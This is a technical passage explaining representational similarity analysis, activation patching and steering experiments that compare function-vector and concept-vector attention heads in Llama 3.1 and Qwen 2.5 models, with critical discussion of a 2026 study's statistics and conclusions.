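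The ceiling depends on the prompts, so scores from different designs are not directly comparable. With three equally common concepts, it would be about 0.82. In the set of 1,050 prompts, about 56% of pairs have the same question type (both open-ended or both multiple choice), and the ceiling for the question-type design matrix is about 0.86. A score of 0.6 for question type is then further from its maximum than a score of 0.5 for concept.

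A score is easier to interpret when divided by its ceiling. The ratio equals $2q - 1$, where $q$ is the probability that a random same-concept pair is more similar than a random different-concept pair. For seven concepts, a score of 0.30 is half the ceiling, so the same-concept pair is more similar 75% of the time.

Ties also cause problems in neuroscience when researchers compare several hypotheses about one brain region. Nili and colleagues warn that Spearman's correlation can favour a crude hypothesis with many ties over a correct, more detailed one. They recommend another rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau_A$, while *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends a version of Spearman's that breaks ties at random. The choice doesn't affect how heads rank against a single design matrix if the similarities have no ties, because all three measures then depend only on the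 average rank of the same-concept pairs.

The size of a score still needs careful interpretation, because about a third of the same-concept pairs in the 1,050 prompts also share a format. The table shows the scores that four idealised heads would get on these prompts, assuming a little noise that only breaks ties.

| What the head writes | Concept score |
|---|---|
| 3 units of concept, 1 of format (like Head A) | 0.60 |
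| 1 unit of concept, 3 of format (like Head B) | 0.33 |
| A separate direction for every combination of concept and format | 0.20 |
| Format only | 0.00 |

In the third row, the head's representations of English and French antonyms have nothing in common, yet its score reaches a third of the ceiling. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a head represents the concept independently of format. Pinier and colleagues give the same warning about their own version of the score. One remedy is to leave out the pairs that share a format, so that only similarities across formats count.

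The second row also shows that Head B scored exactly 0 because there was only one prompt for each combination. With 50 prompts per combination, the many pairs that share both concept and format raise its score to 0.33. That score falls to about 0.06 if noise hides the small difference between similarities of 0.1 and 0.

### What the score leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors it compares. If a head's outputs all shrank to a thousandth of their size, its concept score would stay the same, but their direct contribution to the residual stream would become negligible. A high-scoring head may therefore have little effect because its outputs are small.

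The score also depends only on the head's own outputs, so it would be the same if no later component used them. The concept might lie entirely along a direction that has no effect on later parts of the model, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda call a disconnected direction. Running RSA on more prompts cannot rule this out, so a researcher has to intervene on the model to test it.

A third limitation is that a head can encode a concept without producing similar outputs for it. Suppose a head writes two signals, each either +1 or −1, that agree for antonyms and disagree for plurals. The outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both mean "antonym", but they point in opposite directions. Half of the same-concept pairs would have a similarity of 1 and the other half −1, while all pairs with different concepts would have 0, so the concept score would be about 0. A linear probe would also fail, because no straight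 line separates the two concepts, but a small neural network could easily learn the rule.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme case of this. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use it to show that a system can rely on information at every step of a computation while keeping that information unreadable to standard analyses. The example is not a very realistic picture of a language model. They note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar limits may push trained networks towards simpler codes.

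### RSA and linear probes

According to Nili and colleagues, a probe detects information about chosen categories, while representational similarity analysis tests the geometry of a whole representation. A probe needs only one useful direction, but the concept score uses every direction in the output, so large variation in format can mask a small but perfectly reliable variation in concept.

The concept score has no parameters to train, so it cannot be high merely because a classifier memorised the prompts. This gives RSA a practical advantage over trained probes, which Hewitt and Liang found could learn even random word tags. But RSA may also miss a weak signal that a probe could be trained to detect.

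Opiełka and colleagues examined three function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 70B that were among the ten most causally important in every prompt format. The heads' outputs for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The researchers argue that an abstract, linear representation of the concept in these heads should show up in cosine similarity, and they conclude that no such representation is linearly accessible across formats.

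Head B is a counterexample to this step. Its outputs for the same concept have a similarity of only 0.1 across languages, even though the concept direction is exactly the same in both. With 1 unit of concept and 10 of language, the similarity would be 0.01, and a probe could still read the concept perfectly without noise. Near-orthogonality shows that whatever the outputs share is small compared with the rest. One could check whether they share a concept direction at all by training a probe on open-ended prompts and testing it on multiple-choice ones.

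Another option is to subtract each format's average output before computing the similarities. In the four-prompt example, this removes the language component completely. Head B's same-concept pairs then have a similarity of 1 and all its other pairs −1, which gives a concept score of 1. Head A would also score 1, so the adjusted score could no longer show which head mainly follows the concept. Subtracting the averages is therefore useful for finding heads with a shared concept signal, but not for finding those in which that signal dominates.

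One of the two measures can also change without the other in a single model. Pinier and colleagues trained a classifier to identify abstract sequence patterns from the outputs of 73 heads in Llama 3.1 70B. They also measured how well the similarities among those outputs matched between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Removing 130 other heads lowered this match from 0.401 to about 0.341, but the classifier still identified the pattern on every trial.

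Similarity measures are also mathematically linked to probes. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that researchers use to compare networks. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA in effect measures how well the best linear readouts from two systems agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. A probe for antonyms covers only one such task. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) extends this interpretation to RSA and stresses that RSA's inventors never meant such measures to show that two systems use the same mechanism. Likewise, a high similarity between a head and a design matrix shows only what one could read from the head.

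### Easy features take up more of the activity

Head B matters in practice because trained networks often give unequal shares of their activity to the features they use, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small feed-forward networks to report two features of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to report both with perfect accuracy on new lists, and each feature determined exactly one output.

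The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained over half, and the hard one only about 5%. For comparison, the concept explains 10% of the variation in Head B's four outputs.

The gap narrowed when the networks learned the hard feature first, but the easy feature still dominated. The remaining gap seems to come from the greater number of ways to represent a hard feature. It vanished only when the networks learned the hard feature first and the researchers also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, to include intermediate steps of the calculation. Features present in 10% of training examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

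The hard feature accounted for a small share of the variation but clearly still had a causal effect. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between hidden-layer activity with and without a feature, then added it to or subtracted it from that layer's activity. They could flip the network's answer about either feature without changing its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller change.

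They also used RSA to compare whole networks, measuring the straight-line distance between activity vectors, which depends directly on the vectors' size. Two networks that each computed a pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave similar results, so the concept score's use of cosines does not protect it from this problem.

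The bias does not always run in the same direction, so giving harder features more weight would not reliably correct it. In networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of single objects, a plain convolutional design favoured colour, the easiest feature, while residual networks, whose layers add their results to a running sum as transformers do, favoured shape, the hardest. In transformers that read strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variation in one part of the model, and the identity of a single bracket explained the most in another.

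These were small networks on artificial tasks, so we can't assume the exact proportions hold for a language model's attention heads, but the same problem could plausibly arise there. The bracketed options of a multiple-choice prompt appear directly in the text, while a model has to infer from several examples that the task is antonyms. If format is the easier feature in this sense, a head could use the concept and still get a low concept score. A high score is stronger evidence, at least if it holds across formats, because the concept must then stand out against everything else in the head's output.

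One could object that a feature's share of the activity is a real property of the network, so "bias" is the wrong word. Lampinen and colleagues have some sympathy with this view in their 2025 paper, since the share affects how large a push it takes to change the output. The share can also affect later learning. The 2024 study trained new classifiers on a network's activity, using labels that both features predicted equally well, and the classifiers tended to rely on the easy feature once the features were good predictors. Lampinen and colleagues are concerned that people infer that whatever explains the most variation matters most to the computation.

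They doubt that a different similarity measure would solve the problem. A measure that ignored how much variation each direction carries would give equal weight to noise, and in their simple network all but two directions in the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to the output. Causal tests do not fully solve the problem either if researchers use RSA or a similar analysis to choose where to intervene. The average indirect effect avoids this shortlisting problem because researchers calculate it by patching every head in the model.

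## Seven word relations in four models: two nearly separate sets of heads

A researcher can rank all the heads in a model by patching effect and again by concept score. Opiełka and colleagues first compared these two rankings in their 2025 preprint, using the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model family from Meta. They wanted to know why FV heads follow the input format so closely. One possible reason was that Todd and colleagues had found FV heads using only English open-ended prompts, which give no advantage to heads that work the same way in French or in multiple choice.

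They therefore calculated the patching effects for antonyms twice, once on English open-ended prompts and once on a mixture that also included French and multiple-choice prompts. The two lists of the top 100 heads overlapped by 89%, and the effects correlated strongly. Many heads with high concept scores still ranked low by patching effect. Opiełka and colleagues concluded that patching probably missed the heads that encode the concept because of the method itself, not the choice of prompts.

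The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the English prompts are part of the mixture and the two lists therefore share some of their data. An average over formats also mostly reflects the formats with the largest effects. When the same researchers later patched activity from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, the best head raised the right answer's probability by only 0.02. If effects within multiple choice are similarly small, a head that mattered only there would have had little chance of entering the mixed list.

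### The right concept behind a wrong answer

The preprint's concept score covered the antonym, category and translation relations. A concept vector was the summed output of the three highest-scoring heads. For prompts with the same relation, these vectors had a mean similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues then split 300 open-ended prompts into the 168 the model answered correctly and the 132 it got wrong. They left out multiple-choice prompts because the model got over 90% of them right. The concept vectors could carry the right concept even when the answer was wrong. The researchers see CV heads as feature detectors that pick up the relation in the early and middle layers, whether or not later layers use it.

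An answer counts as wrong here if its first token isn't the expected one. A model that continues "goofy" with "sensible" when the word list has "serious" has still applied the relation correctly, and the researchers mention ambiguous questions as one cause of errors. So the concept vector doesn't depend on the model producing the expected word, but the model may still have used the concept in many of the 132 cases.

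With one solved example, the concept vectors in Llama 3.1 70B grouped prompts mainly by surface features, and with two they grouped them much more by concept. Concept scores and accuracy then rose together up to about five examples and levelled off. This would fit if the model needs the representation to do the task, but more examples could also improve both the scores and accuracy without either causing the other.

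### No shared code for "previous" and "next"

For two further relations, the model had to name the previous or next item, either in a familiar list (Monday → Tuesday) or in a scrambled row, where the answer was the letter or word just before or after a star. No head scored above 0.16 on these relations, whereas the best head for antonyms, categories and translation scored 0.75.

Different ceilings do not explain the gap, since the ceiling is about 0.82 for three equally common concepts and 0.87 for two. A score of 0.75 is close to the maximum, while a score of 0.16 means a same-concept pair is more similar than a different-concept pair only about 59% of the time. Yet Llama 3.1 70B answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the scrambled rows correctly.

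Opiełka and colleagues infer that the model solves these tasks without a reusable concept of "next", and they link this to poor generalisation. They tested the model with 20 prompts per alphabet on letter-string puzzles, in which "abc" becomes "abd" and "ghi" should become "ghj". Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with the lightest reshuffling of the letters and 0% with the heaviest. It was 15% with an alphabet of symbols, where guessing would give 10%.

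The link is plausible but not well established, because accuracy was already low with the normal alphabet and nobody intervened on the model to see whether a shared representation would help. The score could also have missed a more limited representation of "next". If a head perfectly separated "next" from "previous" in familiar lists but produced only noise on the scrambled rows, only a ninth of the same-concept pairs would stand out, and the head would score about 0.10. A model with several such heads could get nearly every list question right without any head exceeding 0.16. The researchers also acknowledge that their method would miss a nonlinear code, and that simple features can mask complex ones in this kind of analysis.

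### The 2026 design

For the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Opiełka and colleagues dropped "previous" and "next" and expanded the set of word relations to seven: antonyms (hot → cold), categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), synonyms (big → large), translation (house → maison), past tense (run → ran) and plurals (cat → cats). They also added two models from another family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

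Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. Open-ended prompts had five solved examples, and multiple-choice prompts had only three, to keep them short. The 1,050 prompts behind the concept score cover all 21 combinations of relation and format. Most of the word pairs came from Todd and colleagues. GPT-4o generated the categories and the causes and effects, and the translation service DeepL produced the French and Spanish versions.

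A model could answer some of the multiple-choice questions without working out which relation is being tested, and this affects several of the results. In one antonym question, the question word is "unveil" and the options are "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal". The three wrong options are random answers to other antonym questions, so "conceal" is the only one with any connection to "unveil". In the plural questions, every option is a plural, so the model only has to match "cat" with "cats".

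The average patching effects cover all 21 combinations except in Qwen 2.5 72B. There, the researchers excluded the French and multiple-choice sets for categories, because their effects were unusually large and had two separate peaks. The top five heads were the same with or without these sets, but that does not show how much the rest of the list changed.

### How many heads the two rankings share

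Opiełka and colleagues took the top K heads from each ranking and counted how many appeared in both. To interpret the counts, one needs to know how many heads two unrelated sets would share. If a model has N heads, each head in one set has a probability of K/N of also being in the other. There are K such heads, so the expected overlap is

$$K \times \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers with 32 heads each for the 8B model and 80 layers with 64 heads each for the 70B model. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers with 28 heads each for the 7B model and 80 layers with 64 heads each for the 72B model. In all four models, groups of heads share some of their matrices to save memory, but each head has its own attention weights and output, so it counts separately. The table shows the number of heads in both sets, with the number expected by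 chance in brackets.

| Model | Heads | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 (0.01) | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.10) | 1 (0.39) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.002) | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.02) | 0 (0.08) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 (0.01) | 0 (0.03) | 0 (0.13) | 4 (0.51) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 (0.002) | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.08) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

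The two methods rank different heads highest. Their top fives share no heads in any model, and between 61 and 94 of their top 100 heads differ, depending on the model. But the top-100 sets share about three times as many heads as expected by chance in three of the models, and more than six times as many in Qwen 2.5 72B.

To test whether an overlap exceeds chance, the researchers used the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Imagine an urn with one ball for every head in the model and a mark on each of the K heads with the largest patching effects. If one draws K balls at random, the probability that exactly $s$ of them are marked is

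$$P(s) = \frac{\binom{K}{s}\,\binom{N-K}{K-s}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to draw $s$ marked balls and $K-s$ unmarked ones, and the denominator counts all possible draws. Adding up $P(s)$ from the observed overlap to $K$ gives the probability of an overlap at least that large. For Llama 3.1 70B at $K = 100$, the probability of six or more shared heads is 1.3%. For the 13 shared heads in Qwen 2.5 72B, it is about 1 in 20 million. At the usual 5% threshold, the overlap is significantly larger than chance in all four models at $K = 100$ and in all but Llama 3.1 70B at $K = 50$. At $K = 20$ it is significant only in Qwen 2.5 7B, and at smaller $K$ it is not significant in any model.

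Two random sets of five heads would almost never share a head in models of this size, so the zeros in the left-hand columns are what we would expect from unrelated rankings. They rule out that both methods find the same few heads, since the overlap would then be close to five, but they cannot show that a head ranked high by one method is less likely than chance to be ranked high by the other.

The overlap looks larger in the smaller models mostly because 100 heads are a larger share of a smaller model. They make up about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in the 70B model. Among the top 2% of heads in each, the overlap is 1 head out of 20 in the 8B model and 6 out of 100 in the 70B model, which is practically the same rate.

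The two sets may also share more heads than expected by chance simply because they come from similar layers. The urn model treats every head as equally likely to be chosen, but the average patching effect and the average concept score rise and fall over similar layers. If both sets came from the same third of the layers, the expected number of shared heads would triple to about six in Llama 3.1 70B, which is the number found. The real sets may be that concentrated, since when Pinier and colleagues scored this model's heads on abstract sequences, the 150 highest concept scores all fell within 18 of its 80 layers. A fairer test would draw random heads with the same distribution over layers as the real sets.

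By contrast, noise in the patching ranking makes the two rankings look less related than they are. Most heads have an effect close to zero and only a few have a large one, so the order of heads far down the list may depend on small differences between prompts. This noise probably doesn't account for most of the disagreement, though, because the rankings also differ in their very top heads, whose effects stand out most.

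### What the two sets of heads group together

The summed outputs of the two sets also differ. For each prompt, Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top FV heads into a function vector and those of the top CV heads into a second vector. With five heads per set in Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for prompts in the same type of format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven concepts. Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same concept gave nearly orthogonal function vectors.

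Concept vectors grouped prompts by concept across the formats. Their mean similarity within a format type was 0.55, which the researchers take as a sign that the vectors retain some information about format. But a component shared by all the vectors would raise every similarity, so 0.55 indicates a format effect only if prompts that differ in both format and concept have a lower mean similarity.

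In all four models, whatever the number of heads, the concept vectors had higher concept scores than the function vectors and lower scores for question type (open-ended or multiple choice). The higher concept scores are partly due to selection, because the researchers chose CV heads that scored well on the same measure. The function vectors' higher question-type scores are more informative, because the patching procedure doesn't directly select heads for separating question types.

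In the 2025 preprint, Opiełka and colleagues had already scored the 100 FV heads in Llama 3.1 70B on how strongly they reflected concept, language, question type, response type and whether the answer appears in the prompt. The heads reflected all five to some extent, and question type most strongly. Across the whole model, the heads that best tracked question type and whether the answer appears in the prompt were in early layers, those for concept in early to middle layers, and those for language and response type in late layers.

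### Patching between formats

Patching within a single format might favour heads whose output is specific to that format. A head's average output on multiple-choice prompts will suit a corrupted multiple-choice prompt even if it would not work in other formats. Opiełka and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Llama 3.1 70B, patching clean activity from one format into corrupted prompts from another. A head that represents the concept in the same way across formats should score well on this test.

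| Clean activity from | Patched into | Largest average indirect effect | Top five heads also among top five FV heads | Top five heads also among top five CV heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
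| English, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

For patches into open-ended prompts, most of the top heads are the original FV heads and none are CV heads, even when the activity comes from multiple-choice prompts. One head in layer 31 is in the top five for every combination. The absence of CV heads is quite convincing evidence that they can't restore the task individually, because this is the setting where we would expect them to do so.

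The two patches into multiple choice are much less informative, because the largest effects are so small that the order of the heads may be mostly noise. The effects may be small partly because of how the questions are designed. If the model can find "conceal" by its connection to "unveil", corrupting the solved examples does little harm and patching has little to restore. The position of the right option is also random, so a head's average output contains no information about whether to answer (a) or (d).

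On their conference poster, Opiełka and colleagues say that abstract representations are "mechanistically separate from causal representations". The patching results support a narrower claim, that no single top CV head can restore the task from a corrupted prompt. Several CV heads could still have an effect together, or the model could depend on them in normal runs.

### Answering in words instead of letters

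The answer is a letter in the original multiple-choice prompts and a word in the open-ended ones, so function vectors might separate the two formats only because the model is preparing a different kind of output. The last token also differs. It is a colon in open-ended prompts and an opening bracket in multiple-choice prompts, and it partly determines a head's output at that position.

Opiełka and colleagues tested the first possibility by removing the letters from the options, so that the model had to answer with a word, such as "flat" for "spherical". These prompts also end with a colon, so the change removes the bracket too. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for multiple-choice prompts still formed a separate group and the concept vectors still did not. The kind of answer therefore does not explain the separation. The remaining differences could, and they include the list of options,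 the presence of the answer in the prompt and the wording around each question.

### Heads that matter in every format

A function vector sums the outputs of several heads, some of which might deal with the concept and others with the demands of multiple choice, such as comparing options. If so, removing the format-specific heads should leave a cleaner representation of the concept. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B by patching effect separately for each format. Three heads were in the top ten for all three formats, and six for multiple choice only.

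These numbers are further reason to doubt the 89% overlap in the preprint. Most of the best heads for multiple choice are not among the best for open-ended prompts, and averaging over formats hides this. Davidson and colleagues similarly found mostly different heads for instructions and for solved examples. Which heads have large patching effects seems to depend a good deal on how the prompt presents the task.

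Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of the three common heads grouped by concept more clearly than those of the six format-specific heads, although outputs for different concepts were still quite similar. The common heads did no better than the full function vector at grouping prompts by concept across formats. Their outputs for the same concept were still nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so the format-specific heads did not cause the separation between formats.

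### Does near-orthogonality rule out a shared concept?

Opiełka and colleagues take the near-orthogonal outputs as a sign that an FV head encodes something like "antonym in multiple choice" rather than just "antonym". But Head B in the earlier four-prompt example also had dissimilar outputs across languages, even though its concept direction was the same in both. Function vectors could also share a concept direction despite being nearly orthogonal.

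To see how little the measured similarities can tell us about this, write a function vector as

$$v = m + d$$

where $m$ is a large part that depends only on the format and $d$ is a remainder that depends on the concept. For simplicity, suppose that $m$ and $d$ are orthogonal, that the remainders for different concepts are orthogonal too, and that each part has a fixed length. Two prompts in the same format but with different concepts then have a similarity of

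$$\frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert d \rVert^2}$$

If this is 0.90, the remainder makes up only 10% of the squared length. When the same concept appears in two formats whose format parts are orthogonal, the similarity is then 0.10 if the remainders are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. "Nearly orthogonal" therefore fits both a perfectly shared concept and one that isn't shared at all. The common heads separate concepts to some extent within multiple choice, so they have such a remainder, but it is an open question whether it points the same way in open-ended prompts.

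The cross-format patches give some evidence that FV heads carry information about the concept across formats. Patching in activity from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right English open-ended answer by up to 0.23, mostly through FV heads, so later layers could evidently use something in that activity despite its unusual format. Opiełka and colleagues accept that function vectors contain abstract information about the task and work across formats to some degree. But the gain might not come from the concept. Patching also removes the head's corrupted output, which may have been lowering the probability of the right answer, and the replacement might only signal that the examples follow some consistent rule. A good control would be to patch the head's average for plurals into a corrupted antonym prompt. If that helped just as much, the gain would have nothing to do with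 antonyms.

In another part of the model, the residual stream, format can dominate a whole vector while a smaller part of it follows the task. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied factual relations, such as country to capital, in Llama 3 8B. They picked out about 70 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions by finding the directions that varied most closely with the right answers. They then took five relations in three formats, subtracted the activity without examples from the activity with them, and used the silhouette score to measure how well the results separated by relation and by format. This score compares a vector's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and around 0 for groups that overlap.

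| Part of the residual stream | Separation by relation | Separation by format |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 dimensions | 0.112 | 0.129 |
| The selected dimensions | 0.411 | −0.007 |
| All the others | 0.022 | 0.173 |

Format is slightly more prominent than the relation in the full vectors, but in the selected dimensions the vectors group by relation and hardly at all by format. These dimensions also have a causal effect. In the main experiment, patching them into corrupted prompts restored 79% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the others restored none.

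This undermines the general inference from whole-vector similarity to the absence of a shared subspace, but it does not settle the case of the three FV heads. Tang and colleagues examined the residual stream at layer 30 of 32 and used no multiple-choice formats. They also chose the directions based on how those directions related to the answers. Because layer 30 is so close to the output, the groups may partly reflect the kind of answer the model is about to give, such as a city, rather than the relation that leads to it.

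Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to whether a vector will work in another format. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted vectors for 12 tasks in six models, using eight differently worded templates per task, and tested each vector on the other templates. The similarity between two templates' vectors had almost no relation to how well one worked in place of the other. After accounting for the task, similarity explained at most 1.1% more of the variation in accuracy. These vectors were average differences in the residual stream, not sums of head outputs. All the templates were open-ended, so they differed less from each other than open-ended prompts differ from multiple-choice ones.

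Whether the common heads share a concept direction therefore remains open without a probe trained on one format and tested on the other.

### What a single concept score can miss

Each head received one concept score for all seven concepts together. Opiełka and colleagues point out that this may overlook heads that specialise in a single concept. Suppose a head produces the same output for every antonym prompt, in all three formats, and only noise for the other six concepts. Antonyms make up a seventh of the same-concept pairs, so the head gets about a seventh of the maximum score, or 0.09 out of 0.60. If its output for the other six concepts were constant instead of noisy, it would still score only about 0.17. In either case, the head would not come near the top of the ranking, even though it detects antonyms very well.

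Patching effects are also averaged over concepts, so both rankings favour heads that work across many concepts. The overlap table therefore provides little information about heads that specialise in one concept. The heads that encode antonyms and those that produce them may overlap more than the general sets do. Ranking heads separately for each concept would test this.

The concept score may also reflect something other than the relation between question and answer. For several of the relations, the answers are all the same kind of word. Plural questions have plural answers in every format, and past-tense questions have past-tense verbs as answers. A head that represented only the kind of word could group these prompts correctly without representing the relation. Antonyms and synonyms offer a cleaner comparison because the answers to both can be almost any kind of word. A separate score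 for that pair would show how much of the grouping depends on the relation.

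## Steering with each set of heads

Patching tests one head at a time at its normal strength, so it could miss an effect that CV heads have on the answer only as a group or with a stronger signal. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues steered the model by summing the outputs of the top CV heads, multiplying the sum by 10 or 15 and adding it to the residual stream. They then did the same with the top FV heads.

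### Two tasks in one prompt

The test prompts contain examples of two tasks. Three examples of the task under study come first, followed by two of English-to-French translation, as in this prompt from the conference poster by Opiełka and colleagues:

rich → poor, pretty → ugly, funny → boring, fast → rapide, strong → fort, start → ?

Both "end" and "début" would be reasonable answers, but models tend to continue the pattern of translations in the prompt. Steering is meant to make them answer "end" instead.

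For each concept and format, the researchers summed the top K heads' average outputs on 50 ordinary prompts. This gave three vectors per concept for each set of heads: one from open-ended English, one from open-ended French and one from multiple choice. If $v$ is one of these vectors, steering at layer $\ell$ changes the stream at the last token of the test prompt to

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

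where $\alpha$ is the scaling factor. The outcome measure is the change in the probability of the expected English answer $y$,

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{after}}(y) - P_{\text{before}}(y)$$

averaged over 100 prompts per concept.

For each model, the researchers tried values of K from 1 to 50 and of $\alpha$ from 1 to 15 on antonym prompts only, and kept the pair with the largest average effect across the three formats. The best K was 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, 3 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 5 in the two large models. The best $\alpha$ was 10, except in Qwen 2.5 72B, where it was 15, the largest value they tried.

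Function vectors and concept vectors share the same K and $\alpha$ in each model, but they may differ in length. If FV heads write larger outputs than CV heads, steering with a function vector is a larger intervention at the same $\alpha$, which could partly explain its larger effect.

### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.1 70B in which the last question is "salty". They added each kind of vector at the layer where its English version worked best. Without steering, the model gives a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the five tokens whose probability rose most with each vector, in percentage points.

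| Vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6, taste +3, uns +2 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3, taste +3, uns +3 |
| French, open-ended | su +31, dou +27, frais +5, fade +5, ins +3 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3, uns +3, taste +2 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1, line break +1, space +0, closing bracket +0 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4, uns +3, taste +3 |

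With vectors from English prompts, the two kinds have similar effects, and the function vector is somewhat stronger. The French function vector also produces antonyms, but in French. "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. Together they gain 58 points, about as much as "sweet" gains from the English function vector. $\Delta P$ counts only the English answer, so this scores as a failure even though the model has switched from translating to giving opposites. The French function vector clearly carries the language as well as the antonym relation.

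The multiple-choice function vector, by contrast, almost entirely boosts an opening bracket. The bracket makes some sense as the start of an answer such as "(a)", because the test prompt ends before any bracket, whereas the multiple-choice prompts used to build the vector already end with one. But "sweet" is not among the top five gains, the smallest of which round to zero, so these gains don't show that the vector came from antonym prompts.

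The concept vector raises "sweet" more than any other token in all three cases. It is weaker when it comes from multiple choice, but it raises the same five tokens.

### Other concepts and languages

The pattern in the example holds fairly well across the seven concepts and four models. Function vectors have the largest effects when they come from English open-ended prompts. Their effects often shrink when they come from another format, especially multiple choice, although there are exceptions for a few combinations of concept and model. Concept vectors' largest effects are smaller, but they more often keep a positive effect in every format.

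Function vectors from French prompts substantially raise the probability of the French version of the answer in the 70B and 72B models, but have a negligible effect in the two smaller models. Concept vectors barely change that probability in any of the models.

Function vectors from Spanish prompts raise the French version almost as much, even though the test prompts contain no Spanish. Opiełka and colleagues infer that the vector carries a general signal for translation or a foreign language. The model then probably chooses French because it is the only foreign language in the test prompt. If so, function vectors are not completely tied to the format they came from either.

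To compare the effects of different formats on the whole output, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Let $p_{\text{EN}}$ be the model's next-token distribution after steering with the English vector and $p_{\text{other}}$ the distribution after steering with the French or multiple-choice one. Then

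$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_x p_{\text{other}}(x) \log \frac{p_{\text{other}}(x)}{p_{\text{EN}}(x)}$$

For each concept, they averaged the divergence over the five layers where the English vector worked best. Concept vectors had the lower average in all four models, and the gap was wider for multiple choice than for French.

This measure of consistency depends on the size of the gains, although Opiełka and colleagues present it as one that doesn't. A vector that did nothing would score a perfect 0. Suppose only three tokens are possible: the English antonym, the French antonym and the French translation, with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80% before steering. The table shows two invented pairs of vectors that are equally tied to their language, since each vector raises the probability of only the antonym in its own language.

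| | After the English vector | After the French vector | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pair | 80%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 1.46 |
| Weak pair | 20%, 10%, 70% | 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.07 |

The weak pair looks about 20 times as consistent only because its effects are smaller. Small effects may also explain some of the concept vectors' advantage, and dividing each divergence by the vector's distance from the unsteered distribution would help to correct for this. They can't explain the "salty" example, though, where the concept vectors had large effects that were still similar.

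The best evidence that concept vectors carry a relation without its language comes from a Spanish variant of the task. The prompts combined Spanish antonyms, such as "norte → sur", with Spanish-to-English translations, and ended with a Spanish word such as "vivo" (alive). Concept vectors from English antonym prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym "muerto" (dead). If those vectors encoded "give an English antonym", they should have made "dead" more likely instead, especially since the translation examples in the prompt had English answers. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in the original task.

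### What changed after the preprint

The multiple-choice result is new in the 2026 paper. In the 2025 preprint, Opiełka and colleagues steered only with antonym vectors, on prompts with ten examples in random order. Vectors from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, whether they came from FV heads or CV heads. The researchers suggested that concept vectors were similar enough for steering between English and French, but not between English and multiple choice.

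A 35-point gain for "sweet" is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It also conflicts with Nadaf's finding that similarity is a poor guide to whether one vector can replace another. Between the two versions, the researchers went from three relations to seven for selecting the CV heads, gave the model fewer examples in a fixed order, and chose K and $\alpha$ to work well on average across formats, including multiple choice. Any of these changes could explain the different results, so it is unclear how robust the multiple-choice result is to the set-up.

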